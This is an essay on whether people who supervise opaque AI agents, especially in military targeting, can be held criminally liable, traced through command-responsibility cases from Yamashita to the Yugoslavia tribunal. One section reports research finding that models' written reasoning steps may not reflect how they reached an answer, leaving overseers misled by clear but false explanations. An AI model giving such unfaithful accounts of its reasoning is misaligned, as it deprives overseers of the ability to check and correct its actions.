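# Accountability for human overseers who cannot understand the AI agents they supervise

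## What the problem is, and the legal terms it turns on

When an organisation gives an AI system dangerous work, it usually assigns an overseer, a person who can approve, stop or change what the system does. Very often she cannot follow how the system arrived at its output. If the system then causes unlawful harm, does her authority over it justify punishing her? The question can arise wherever people supervise AI, but it is especially pressing in the law of war crimes. Armed forces already use AI to pick targets, and under the doctrine of superior responsibility (or command responsibility), which international law has developed since 1945, a superior can go to prison for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes.

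In criminal law, a prosecutor must normally prove both a wrongful act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Software can now carry out the act, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, but it cannot have a guilty mind, so prosecutors may turn to the nearest person who can, however little control that person had. The paper's example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the human safety driver.

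The opposite result is also possible. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes cases in which nobody meets the threshold for guilt, because the machine picked the target and no human had the required intent or knowledge. Many writers call this a responsibility gap.

Much of the legal writing concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) stress in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the person who activates such a system may not know whom or what it will strike, or where, or when. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) add in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing exactly what the system did.

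That excuse is much weaker for someone who works with a decision support system, software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. She sees and approves a particular target, though she may not understand why the software recommended it.

### An invented case

An officer approves 120 strike nominations from an AI agent in one shift. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps without approval of each step. Tests had shown that 5% of this agent's nominations mistake a civilian for a fighter. Each nomination comes with pages of reasoning that the officer cannot follow, and one of the strikes she approves kills a family.

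The case is fictional, but soldiers already describe similar ones. In 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, published an article about a commander who receives a target recommendation from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. She has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, her legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her, and she has never met the analysts who built the picture of the target. The article complains that Australian commanders must answer for recommendations they "cannot fully audit", while published Australian doctrine does not yet specify the standard they must meet.

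### Four reasons for not understanding

The officer's problem is generally called opacity, which means that people cannot follow why a system produced an output. The word covers several situations that the law has reason to treat differently. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity and AI* that opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so one always has to ask to whom the system is opaque and to what degree.

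Some AI systems are opaque to everyone. A large neural network forms its own patterns from its training data, and its builders cannot say what many of those patterns mean. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call such systems opaque in principle and think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in this way, at least in core respects. Müller distinguishes what experts do not know from what they could not possibly find out, which has some practical importance because research can reduce only the former. Either way, an overseer cannot come to understand a system that nobody can interpret by working harder. If there is fault here, it probably lies in the decision to use the system at all. Bo and her co-authors similarly argue that if a weapon's design prevents users from foreseeing its effects,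 one has to ask whether fielding it was lawful.

In other cases, someone understands the system, or could, but the overseer does not. She may lack the training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that overseers may need new forms of expertise, partly because the signals they must interpret are probabilistic, change over time and sometimes show up only in aggregate. Her employer may also have the explanation and keep it from her, which Müller calls shallow opacity. This kind of ignorance can be remedied, so we can ask who should have remedied it. It could be the overseer, if she took on a job she knew she could not do, or whoever gave her the job.

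A trained overseer with an interpretable system can still fail because there is too much output or too little time, and someone else usually chooses the pace. Wood and Rebera observe that a model may be far too large for even a competent person to examine, and that developers may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. They also point to high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene. Military targeting has not reached that speed, but according to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign in Iran, and it is doubtful how much scrutiny each could have received. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

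The last possibility is that the overseer understands the system's explanation and is still misled by it. Many AI models write out steps before they answer, but these steps may not reflect the process that produced the answer, as the survey *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Developers have tried to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. According to the survey, each method improves some stand-in measure of faithfulness, but the gains may not carry over to other measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that looked inside models for information about whether an answer was correct that was missing from the written steps. This work suggests that researchers may be able to detect a gap from a model's internals even when the text gives no sign of one, but an overseer has only the text.

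Misleading reasoning poses a legal problem that the other situations do not. An overseer who cannot interpret a system, or has no time to read its output, generally knows that she does not understand what it is doing, which gives her a reason to hesitate. An overseer who has read a clear but false explanation may have no such reason. Her confidence is mistaken but sincere, and what a person sincerely believed matters a good deal in criminal law.

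The invented case does not specify which of these describes the officer. She might be someone who "cannot follow" the pages because no one could, because she lacks the training or because she has too little time. The pages might also be an unreliable record of what the agent did.

### The ladder of mental states

Legal systems grade guilty states of mind, from wanting the harm down to never having thought of it. The names and boundaries of these grades vary by country. The table uses the common law grades that Bo and colleagues set out, and illustrates them with variations on the officer's story that add to the facts given above.

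| Mental state | What the prosecutor must show | A version of the officer's approval that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She aimed at the harm | She approves the strike because she wants the family dead |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that the harm would follow | She recognises the people in the house as civilians and approves the strike to keep up her numbers |
| Recklessness | She consciously took an unjustified risk of the harm | She sees signs that this nomination may be wrong and approves it anyway, without good reason |
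| Negligence | She missed a risk that a reasonably careful person would have seen | The signs are on her screen and she does not notice them |
| Strict liability | Nothing about her state of mind | She approved the strike and the family died |

Wilful blindness is a separate category alongside this ladder. A wilfully blind person suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. For example, the officer thinks there may be children in the house and leaves the video feed closed to avoid finding out. Common law courts often treat this as knowledge, on the view that nobody should escape conviction by arranging her own ignorance. But wilful blindness requires an actual suspicion and a deliberate choice, so an officer's inability to understand a document is not enough to make her wilfully blind.

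Civil law countries, which include most of Europe, recognise a further mental state called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that the harm is likely and goes ahead, having accepted it or reconciled herself to it. Lawyers have long argued about how this differs from recklessness. One common answer is that recklessness requires only awareness of the risk, while *dolus eventualis* also requires the person to accept the result or be reconciled to it.

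As a rule, a crime requires intention, which normally includes practical certainty that the result will follow, and carelessness is criminal only where a statute expressly makes it so. Prosecutors must meet stricter requirements to prove a war crime than to prove many domestic offences. The law forbids targeting civilians and launching attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but civilian deaths in war are not in themselves a crime.

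The two most relevant treaties appear to require different mental states for guilt. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers unlawful attacks committed "wilfully", which the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness, but whether it includes *dolus eventualis* is disputed. Bo and colleagues conclude that a user who foresaw that an attack with an autonomous weapon might be indiscriminate, and launched it anyway, might be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Statute.

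The less an overseer understands, the harder it is to prove that she knew what would happen, or even that she saw a particular risk, so opacity tends to leave only lower levels of fault available. Negligence depends on what she ought to have noticed, but Bo and colleagues doubt that it would reliably cover the remaining cases. People tend to trust automated output and monitor it too little, and complicated interfaces and opaque designs can hide risks even from careful users. This makes it hard to say what a reasonable person would have noticed. Later writers on targeting have considered how far a known error rate changes this.

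### Guilt as a participant and guilt as a superior

There are two ways to accuse the officer. The more direct is to say that she took part in an unlawful attack by approving it. She might be a perpetrator, who commits the crime alone or with others, or an accessory, who helps it along. Both roles require some knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the English rule from *Johnson v Youden* that an accessory must "at least know the essential matters" that make up the offence. The paper applies the rule to people who run errands for an AI agent, and notes that an accessory can be guilty even when the principal, the person or agent who carries out the act, is not. So the fact that no court can try the agent would not protect its human helpers under that rule, though their ignorance might.

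Direct guilt is easier to picture for an overseer who approves the agent's actions than for one who only watches. Suppose the agent could launch strikes unless the officer stopped it, and she failed to stop one. The law is unsettled on whether she committed a war crime by that omission. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out, though some national laws cover them.

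Superior responsibility, by contrast, is built around omission. Its three elements are:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
2. She knew of the crime, or was in a position in which the law says she ought to have known.
3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish it.

The underlying crime is the one the subordinates committed, and without it the superior has nothing to answer for. The first element depends on effective control. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, a collection of rulings from the body that took over from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, uses the case law to define this as a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Rank alone does not establish it. In a 2008 appeal concerning the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović, the judges held that the army's military benefit from a detachment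 of foreign fighters did not show that the general controlled it, even though nobody else seemed to control it. Under the third element, a superior need not punish anyone personally and can fulfil the duty to punish by reporting the crime to the competent authorities.

This doctrine is attractive for AI cases because of its second element. Bo and colleagues describe its mental threshold as significantly lower than the one for committing a war crime oneself. The superior need not have wanted the crime. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals asked whether she "had reason to know" of it, and the Rome Statute's test for a military commander is whether she "should have known".

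But the officer in the invented case does not obviously fit the role of superior, because she supervises an AI agent, and it is disputed whether a machine can be a subordinate or commit a crime at all. Her own commander is a more conventional superior, since the officer is human. On one view that Bo and colleagues report, the commander is liable only if the officer committed a chargeable offence with the guilty mind it requires. Her failure to understand the agent could then protect both of them from liability, because she lacks the knowledge needed for the crime, and without her crime there is none for her commander to answer for.

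### Discipline, compensation and the responsibility of states

Even if the officer is found to have committed no crime, the armed forces can discipline her for carelessness well below the criminal threshold. In some states, failing to seek precise information about a target could lead to disciplinary measures or count as an administrative offence. A disciplined officer can lose her post or rank, but discipline does not carry the condemnation of a war crimes conviction, which is one reason it can be imposed for a lower degree of fault.

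To compensate victims, a civil court can order payment on weaker proof than a criminal court needs to convict, and some civil rules, such as those on defective products, can impose liability without fault. For autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be liable for the harm without anyone having to find a guilty individual.

International law already holds states responsible under separate rules, which apply when conduct attributable to a state breaches one of its obligations. These rules do not themselves require that any individual be at fault, although a particular obligation may. Armed forces are organs of the state, so Malik and colleagues argue that attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the act. A state can also commit a breach before anyone fires a weapon, for instance by fielding a new one without the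 legal review that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties.

Even so, the state is not automatically responsible. If a system kills civilians through an error nobody intended, lawyers still disagree about whether the state has broken the law of war or merely had an accident. Even when a state is responsible, its citizens may never learn of it. Malik and colleagues point out that a government's internal records could contain all the evidence needed to attribute an act to the state under international law, yet the government could show none of it to its legislature or the public.

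## Yamashita and the post-war trials, 1945 to 1977

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American forces landed to retake the islands. By the time he surrendered in September 1945, troops under him had murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners on an enormous scale. The US Army tried him in Manila before a military commission of five officers, none of them a lawyer. He argued that he had not known of the crimes and, with his army collapsing, could not have known. Thirty years later, courts and treaty drafters were still working out how much a commander must know before a court may punish him for his troops' crimes.

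### The trial in Manila

Prosecutors charged that Yamashita had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, "permitting them to commit" atrocities. They did not need to show that he had killed anyone or ordered a killing. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), they filed a list of 64 items and added 59 more on the day the hearing opened, three days after giving defence counsel a copy of the additions. One item alleged that troops had mistreated and killed more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. The defence generally did not deny that the crimes had happened.

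His lawyers argued instead that he had no connection with them. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* records their claim that guerrillas and American attacks had wrecked his already poor communications. His units were scattered, and he had been unable to inspect them. Command was also divided, with more than 30,000 troops in the islands outside his authority when he arrived. The naval forces in Manila, who did most of the killing there, came under him only in January 1945, and he said this covered operations but not discipline. He had ordered the evacuation of the city, without success. He testified, "I found myself completely out of touch with the situation."

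Some prosecution witnesses linked Yamashita directly to the crimes. Two Filipinos who had worked with the Japanese side testified to an order to wipe out the population. One of them said a boy had interpreted a key conversation, but the boy denied it. Colonel Hideo Nishiharu, Yamashita's chief military lawyer, said he had told Yamashita there was no time to try a large group of suspected guerrillas, and that Yamashita "just nodded". Soldiers then executed about 600 people. Yamashita denied having this conversation with Nishiharu.

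The prosecutors, however, based their case on how widespread and notorious the atrocities were, rather than on orders. They argued that Yamashita must therefore have known of them if he was making any effort to do his job, and that if he did not know, "it was simply because he took affirmative action not to know."

They also argued that real ignorance would not excuse Yamashita if it was his own fault. He had received some reports from Batangas, had never asked what methods the military police were using, and had made no special attempt to learn about conditions in the prison camps. If he gave all his attention to fighting the Americans and none to the civilians, he did so at his own risk. If he could not control his troops, he should have told his superiors so they could relieve him. The prosecutor compared him to someone in charge of a "dangerous instrumentality" who fails to take the care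 needed to protect other people, a comparison that fits a machine better than an army.

On 7 December 1945, after hearing 286 witnesses, the commission found Yamashita guilty and sentenced him to hang. Its president said it would be "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. He added that where such crimes are widespread and there is "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control" them, the commander may be criminally liable, depending on the crimes and the circumstances. The commission found that Yamashita's troops had committed a series of atrocities, in many cases under the supervision of officers, and that he had failed to provide the effective control the circumstances required. It did not state that he had known of the atrocities. Five of his lawyers pleaded for clemency, objecting that the offence was at worst "unintentional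 ordinary negligence" and that the commission had created a new crime. The military authorities rejected the plea.

### What the Supreme Court left open

Yamashita's lawyers had also gone to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him by six votes to two on 4 February 1946. The army hanged him on 23 February.

According to the official report, reproduced on the legal website Justia, the Court considered only whether the commission had lawful authority to try Yamashita, not whether he was guilty. The justices did not weigh the evidence, and they left the commission's officers to decide whether any measures he had taken were adequate.

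The justices had to decide whether the charge described a violation of the law of war. Chief Justice Stone, whose opinion appears in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, held that it did. He reasoned that the law of war exists to protect civilians and prisoners, and that this purpose would largely fail if a commander could neglect with impunity to take reasonable measures to protect them. He found support in older treaties, including the 1907 Hague rule that an army must be "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". From these he derived a commander's duty to take whatever steps were "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances" to protect civilians and prisoners.

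Under this wording, a commander need not do the impossible. Stone noted that no one claimed the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control. But Stone did not say whether a commander must know of the crimes, or of the danger of them, to breach the duty.

Justice Murphy, dissenting, wrote that the victors had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and were now condemning him for losing that control. They were judging him by "the disorganization which we ourselves created in large part". Murphy believed that international law had never defined the duties of a commander under constant and overwhelming assault, and he did not trust a victor to define them afterwards. He still accepted that enemy commanders could be punished for clear and unlawful failures to prevent atrocities, and he wrote that the problem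 would have been "entirely different" if there had been some element of knowledge of the atrocities.

Justice Rutledge wrote mostly about the unfairness of the procedure, but he also identified the gap in the findings more exactly than anyone else. The United Nations War Crimes Commission reports that he saw no express finding that Yamashita knew of any of the incidents, singly or together. The charge depended on the word "permitting", which could mean knowingly allowing the crimes or merely failing to prevent them, and Rutledge thought such ambiguity had no place in a capital case. He treated knowledge as an essential part of the crime and complained that the only proof of it came from written statements that the defence could not cross-examine. He based this complaint on defence counsel's account, which the government had not disputed but which he had been unable to verify fully. The complaint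 seems too sweeping, since Nishiharu and others had testified on whether Yamashita knew.

### Two readings of the case

Lawyers have drawn two incompatible rules from these trials. Under the first, a commander who fails to control his troops can be guilty even if he did not know of their crimes. Under the second, the court must find that he knew, but may infer this from the scale of the crimes.

The commission's own words are the best evidence for liability without knowledge. Its conclusions do not mention knowledge, and a duty to "discover" crimes makes little sense if only commanders who already know of them can be guilty. The prosecutor had also called it a case of criminal negligence. The strict liability that some readers see in the decision is hard to reconcile with the commission's remark that it is absurd to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits murder,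 or with the attention it gave to the difficulties Yamashita faced.

The evidence that the conviction rested on inferred knowledge comes largely from how people at the time explained it. The commission had recorded the prosecution's argument that Yamashita must have wilfully permitted or secretly ordered crimes on this scale. An army lawyer who reviewed the verdict for General MacArthur's headquarters thought Yamashita must have known. He pointed out that one of Yamashita's generals admitted to being in contact with troops in Manila until 20 February 1945 and with Yamashita until June, and he reasoned that someone must have reported the massacre of 8,000 people. When the international tribunal in Tokyo tried Yamashita's chief of staff, Akira Muto, on much of the same evidence, it called Muto's claim of ignorance "wholly incredible".

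An inference that Yamashita knew of the crimes is probably the better explanation for why the five officers convicted him, but they did not state it in their conclusions. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* treats the scale of the crimes as possible evidence either that he knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops were behaving, and it does not choose between the two. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and the Doctrine of Command Responsibility* describes prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal later asking judges to presume knowledge when crimes were widespread.

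Which reading is right matters a good deal to an overseer of an AI agent. If the number of bad outcomes only helps to prove that she knew about them, she can answer that she did not understand what she was looking at, and a court might believe her. If the offence is failing to find out, that answer helps her little, and the court will ask what she did to find out.

### Warnings, reports and the duty to ask

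Later courts gave fuller reasons. In many cases, much depended on whether the accused had received some warning. In a 1947 Nuremberg judgment described in *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, American judges acquitted Field Marshal Erhard Milch of responsibility for deadly medical experiments at Dachau. He had the authority to stop the experiments so far as the air force was running them, but the evidence did not show he knew that doctors would use unwilling subjects or put lives at risk. The judges mentioned no duty to find out.

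In the other, the tribunal convicted Karl Brandt, who held high authority over Germany's medical services, partly for his inaction over experiments at Ravensbrück. In May 1943, Brandt attended a meeting at which two doctors reported on experiments in which they had deliberately infected people. They had used 75 subjects, and three had died. Brandt did not object or inquire. The judges held that a man in his position had a duty to make "some adequate investigation" of experiments he knew were going on. On the evidence, Brandt, unlike Milch, had been told something that called for questions.

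Some courts used broader language. In the Pohl case, also at Nuremberg in 1947, Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed businesses that used concentration camp labour, said he did not know how the prisoners were treated. The tribunal answered that it was his duty to know. But the same judges declined to hold another SS officer, Erwin Tschentscher, responsible for crimes by men in his supply unit, because the crimes had not been large or long-lasting enough to give him notice. A French appeal court went furthest in 1949, in the Roechling case, which concerned forced labour at a German steelworks. The judges said that a superior has to know what happens in his organisation, so his ignorance can only result from criminal negligence. Because the accused were industrialists, the ruling is an obvious one to cite against a company whose AI agents cause harm, but the Yugoslavia tribunal later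 read such statements more narrowly.

In the Hostages case of 1948, German generals who had served in the Balkans, among them Wilhelm List, claimed not to have seen reports about the killing of civilians, though the reports had reached their headquarters. The judges rejected this defence. They said that reports are sent to a commander for his benefit, and that he cannot ordinarily deny knowing what is in them. If a report is plainly incomplete, he has to ask for more information, and he cannot use his failure to ask as a defence.

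This resembles the position of the officer in the invented case, who has pages of the agent's reasoning in front of her. But the judges assumed that a general who read his reports would understand them, and List's reports described killings in terms any soldier could follow. If the officer's pages mean nothing to her, the Hostages ruling might support a duty to demand an account she can understand, but it offers little guidance when nobody can produce one.

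Later in 1948, the tribunal in the High Command case set a stricter test for the prosecution, refusing to convict generals simply because of their place in the chain of command. The judges said that a high commander in a large modern war cannot follow every detail and may assume that responsible subordinates will act lawfully. His poor supervision was criminal only if it showed "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence". They acquitted Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb over the mistreatment of prisoners of war in his area because a separate chain of command handled prisoners, and he neither knew of the abuse nor had a duty to know. His successor, Georg von Küchler, denied seeing his units' reports of executions, but the judges held him responsible because the reports had reached his headquarters and "it was his business to know".

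A commander can reasonably assume that subordinates will behave lawfully, partly because they are trained people who can themselves be punished. To assume the same of software, a commander needs another reason, such as good test results.

The Tokyo tribunal, which also gave judgment in 1948, considered how governments and armies supervised the treatment of prisoners. It held that officials had to set up a system to prevent abuse and check that it worked. They could be at fault for failing to learn of crimes, and they could not rely on other people's assurances if frequent reports of crimes, or other circumstances, should have led them to inquire further. An overseer who relies on a supplier's promise that an AI agent is safe could face a similar objection once she starts to see failures.

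In the last of the major trials, in 1949, American prosecutors charged Admiral Soemu Toyoda, former commander of the Japanese Combined Fleet, with many of the crimes for which Yamashita had been executed, including those in Manila. The judges asked whether Toyoda knew of the crimes or "should by the exercise of ordinary diligence have learned" of them, a test that was easier for a prosecutor to satisfy than the High Command test. They were also willing to treat him as having notice if the offences were so numerous that a reasonable man could only conclude that he must have known. They acquitted him. On the Manila charges, they found that the naval troops had been under army command, in the chain that led up to Yamashita, so Toyoda had no real authority over them. They also stated that Yamashita must have known what his subordinates were doing, taking a side in the argument about his trial.

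So by 1949 a prosecutor could cite respectable authority for convicting on ordinary carelessness, and a defence lawyer could cite it for requiring something near deliberate indifference. The facts of the cases varied less than the legal standards. Most of the convicted men had received reports, seen conditions for themselves or held office during months of abuses around them.

### My Lai and the trial of Captain Medina

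The United States had to apply these ideas to one of its own officers after the massacre at My Lai. On 16 March 1968, soldiers of Charlie Company killed about 500 unarmed people in the South Vietnamese village. Their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, spent most of the morning on the outskirts, in radio contact with his platoons. Eckhardt (2000), one of the army's prosecutors, writes in *My Lai* that the company met almost no resistance and that Medina's Vietnamese interpreter begged him to stop the killing.

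The prosecution brief in the Medina case, available on the website Famous Trials, contains two rules. In one passage, a commander is criminally responsible only if he knowingly takes part in his men's crimes or knowingly fails to stop them. In another, which deals with war crimes, he is also responsible if he "should have knowledge" of them through reports or other means. The judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, required actual knowledge. He instructed the jury that Medina was responsible only if he knew that his men were killing civilians or about to do so, and then wrongfully failed to act. Medina's presence at the scene was not enough, and the jury could not infer knowledge merely because he was in command.

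The instruction made the timing of Medina's knowledge the main question at trial. In Howard's summary of the evidence, the prosecution contended that Medina knew of the killings by some time between 9.30 and 10.30 at the latest, from what he saw and heard and from his conversation with the interpreter, and that more civilians died before he ordered a ceasefire. Medina answered that he had seen only a few bodies, which he attributed to artillery and helicopter fire, and that the killing was over by the time he realised his troops were out of control. A press report on Famous Trials (1971) noted that early prosecution witnesses were vague about exact times. A lie detector test had indicated that Medina knew of the killings between 7.30 and 9.00, but Eckhardt explains that the court could not admit the result. The prosecution could, however, use Medina's own statement that he gave the order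 to stop at 10.25.

The jury acquitted Medina in September 1971. If Howard had adopted the "should have knowledge" rule, the prosecutors could have argued that hours of gunfire with no enemy shooting back obliged a commander to go and look. Instead, they had to prove when Medina realised what was happening.

The contrast with Yamashita is uncomfortable, since an American commission had sentenced a Japanese general to hang without expressly finding that he knew of the crimes. This is partly because the army did not prosecute Medina for a war crime. Eckhardt says that My Lai did not technically qualify, because the victims were not enemy nationals in occupied territory, and so the army charged Medina with ordinary offences under the US military code. The Medina trial is therefore weak authority on international law, but it illustrates well how much an overseer gains if prosecutors must prove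 what she actually realised, particularly when the events take minutes and nobody recorded what she was thinking.

### The compromise of 1977

States finally wrote a general rule into a treaty at the Geneva diplomatic conference that produced Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86(2), superiors can face criminal or disciplinary penalties over a subordinate's breach if they knew that he was committing it or was about to, or if they "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" as much, given their situation at that moment. They must also have failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

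The final wording was narrower than earlier proposals. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed "knew or should have known", and the United States had suggested "should reasonably have known", but the conference adopted neither. Under the final text, the prosecutor has to point to information that the superior had. The French version is narrower still because it omits "should" and refers to information enabling superiors to reach the conclusion.

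Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by those under their command or control, suppress them where necessary and report them. Commanders must make sure, according to their level of responsibility, that their forces know the rules. A commander who becomes aware of a past or impending breach must take steps to prevent it or, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

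Under the two articles, a commander can fail in his duty without being punishable for his subordinates' crimes. If he sets up no way of learning what his forces are doing, he may well be neglecting his duty to prevent breaches. But Article 86 makes him responsible for their crimes only if he had information, and he may have made sure that none reached him. The Roechling judges would have convicted him for that, though it is much less clear that a court could do so under the 1977 wording.

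It is unclear whether the officer in the invented case has such information. She has the 5% error rate from the tests, but that is a warning about the agent in general and does not identify the nomination that killed the family. A run of reports about earlier strikes on civilians would be stronger evidence against her. Even then, the article is about breaches by a "subordinate", and whether software can be one is a separate dispute.

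### Ignorance imposed and ignorance chosen

By his own account, Yamashita lost track of his troops because an enemy was destroying his army, and Murphy objected that the accusers were punishing him for ignorance they had caused. An overseer usually cannot follow an AI agent because someone on her own side chose to use one that people cannot follow. A commander who freely chooses to field such a system cannot raise Murphy's objection.

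If this difference matters, then a court should look for fault earlier, in the decision to deploy. Criminal lawyers already reason this way. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel does nothing deliberate when he crashes, but he may have been reckless to keep driving while exhausted. A court could similarly ask what the person who chose the system knew about its errors, what tests she could have ordered, and whether she limited its use to make up for not understanding it. The American scholar Quincy Wright made a similar point about Yamashita in a comment quoted in *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*. He thought that commanders must discipline their troops well enough beforehand that the troops obey the law even when the commander has largely lost practical control of them. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to that discipline is testing before use.

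But the person who chose the system is often not the one supervising it. The officer's superiors may have given her the agent and told her to use it. Her ignorance is then imposed on her, though by her own side, and she deserves more of Murphy's sympathy than whoever bought the software. The Manila prosecutors said that a general who cannot control his troops must tell his superiors. She can likewise report that she cannot check the nominations, or refuse to approve them. How much a court should expect of her depends on whether anyone would have listened and what would have happened to her if she had refused.

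Choosing an opaque system also does not amount to knowing about a crime. A commander who picks one because it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces has not taken "affirmative action not to know". If she rejected an equally accurate system because its records would have shown her things she preferred not to see, that would be wilful blindness or close to it. Even then, a prosecutor relying on superior responsibility would have to prove an underlying crime and her effective control over whoever committed it.

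The line between imposed and chosen ignorance is also not very sharp. Yamashita never inspected the prison camps, although some were close to his headquarters, and he alone was responsible for that. If an enemy jams the link to an autonomous weapon, the commander has not chosen to lose contact, but any competent planner would have expected it.

A less obvious but perhaps more important difference is that Yamashita said he lacked news of what his troops were doing, while an overseer may have plenty of news about what an AI agent has done and lack only an explanation of why. The post-war courts convicted commanders for ignoring crimes, and did not require them to understand their soldiers' thinking. If strike reports show that an agent keeps hitting civilians, its overseer has the sort of warning that counted against List and von Küchler, even if she cannot follow any of the agent's reasoning.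 Opacity gives her a better defence for the first unlawful strike, when there is no pattern yet and the only warning may have been in reasoning she could not understand.

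## What the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals meant by "had reason to know", 1998 to 2014

The 1977 treaty tied a superior's guilt to the information he had, but no international court had to interpret that rule until the UN Security Council set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY) in 1993 and Rwanda (the ICTR) in 1994. Their statutes required that the superior "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. The phrase "had reason to know" matters most for an overseer who cannot follow an AI agent, because if she did not know what the agent was doing, a prosecutor has to show that she had reason to.

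### The Čelebići appeal

The phrase "had reason to know" got its lasting meaning in a case about a prison camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judges held in 1998 that a superior had reason to know if he had information indicating a need for further investigation. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that a superior should also be guilty if he lacked such information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it.

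The appeal judges refused, reasoning in ICTY (2001) that a superior is guilty of failing to act despite what he knows, and that the statute contains no separate offence of failing to find out. They also found no general duty to know in customary international law that would make a superior who breached it responsible for his subordinates' crimes. A commander who loses track of his troops, or never sets up a system for monitoring them, may face military discipline, but he is not necessarily a criminal. However, the judges allowed a court to presume that a superior knew if he had the means to find out and deliberately refrained.

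They required some warning, but general information is enough if it would put a superior on notice of possible unlawful acts. It can be written or oral, and it need not come through a reporting system or describe a particular crime. Their example was a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. They also cited the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 treaty, which lists the tactical situation and the troops' level of training as possible sources of notice. The superior need not have read the information, as long as it was available to him. In each case, though, a court must consider "the specific situation of the superior concerned at the time".

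Under the appeal judges' standard, a commander who ignores a vague hint is worse off than one who runs his command so carelessly that no hint reaches him. This is odd if the doctrine exists to make commanders control their troops. *The Mens Rea of Superior Responsibility as Developed by ICTY Jurisprudence*, a 2001 article, criticises the standard as apparently inconsistent with the principle of superior responsibility. The judges thought it would be unfair to hold a commander liable for his soldiers' murders whenever he failed to stay informed, because that would be close to strict liability or liability for negligence.

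The ruling on knowledge did not change anyone's verdict. The trial judges had found that the defendant it concerned, Zejnil Delalić, had no authority over the camp, and he argued that the point did not need deciding. The appeal judges decided it anyway because of its general importance, and later judges treated it as settled. But the appeal judges left open whether the law is the same for civilian superiors, so the ruling is a less certain guide for a company manager than for an officer. They also remarked that a duty to inquire further on the basis of general information hardly differs from the "should have known" test in some post-war cases, which makes the distinction they were drawing less clear.

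### Yamashita as a case about warnings

The prosecutors had argued that the post-war trials created a duty to know, so the judges had to explain the Manila commission's remark about a commander's failure to "discover and control" widespread crimes. They stressed how widespread the crimes were, and could not see how Yamashita and his staff could have stayed ignorant of them for nearly eleven months. They read the commission as implying that he had enough notice to require an investigation. On this reading, Yamashita was guilty of failing to follow up a warning, and a commander who has received no warning has no duty to "discover" anything.

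The appeal judges treated the other cases similarly. List had received reports. Hermann Roechling, the steelworks owner, could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his plants. Mummenthey actually knew about the conditions in his enterprises, so the Nuremberg tribunal did not need its remark about his duty to know. The appeal judges concluded that every court that had mentioned such a duty had also found that the accused was on notice.

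This is a fair account of the Mummenthey ruling, but the account of Yamashita adds a finding that the commission had not expressed, which the judges inferred from the scale and duration of the crimes. An overseer's lawyer would still much rather cite this version of Yamashita, because it requires a prosecutor who can prove only that an agent carried out many unlawful strikes to also persuade the court that someone in the overseer's position would have had information about them.

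### Two answers in the Blaškić case

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. His trial ended in March 2000, before the Čelebići appeal, and his judges disagreed with the Čelebići trial judges. In ICTY (2000), they reviewed the same post-war cases and concluded that a commander is liable if he failed to use the means available to him to learn of a crime, should have known of it, and was criminally derelict in not knowing. They did not think the 1977 treaty had narrowed this rule because, according to the Red Cross commentary, a commander's role obliges him to stay constantly informed.

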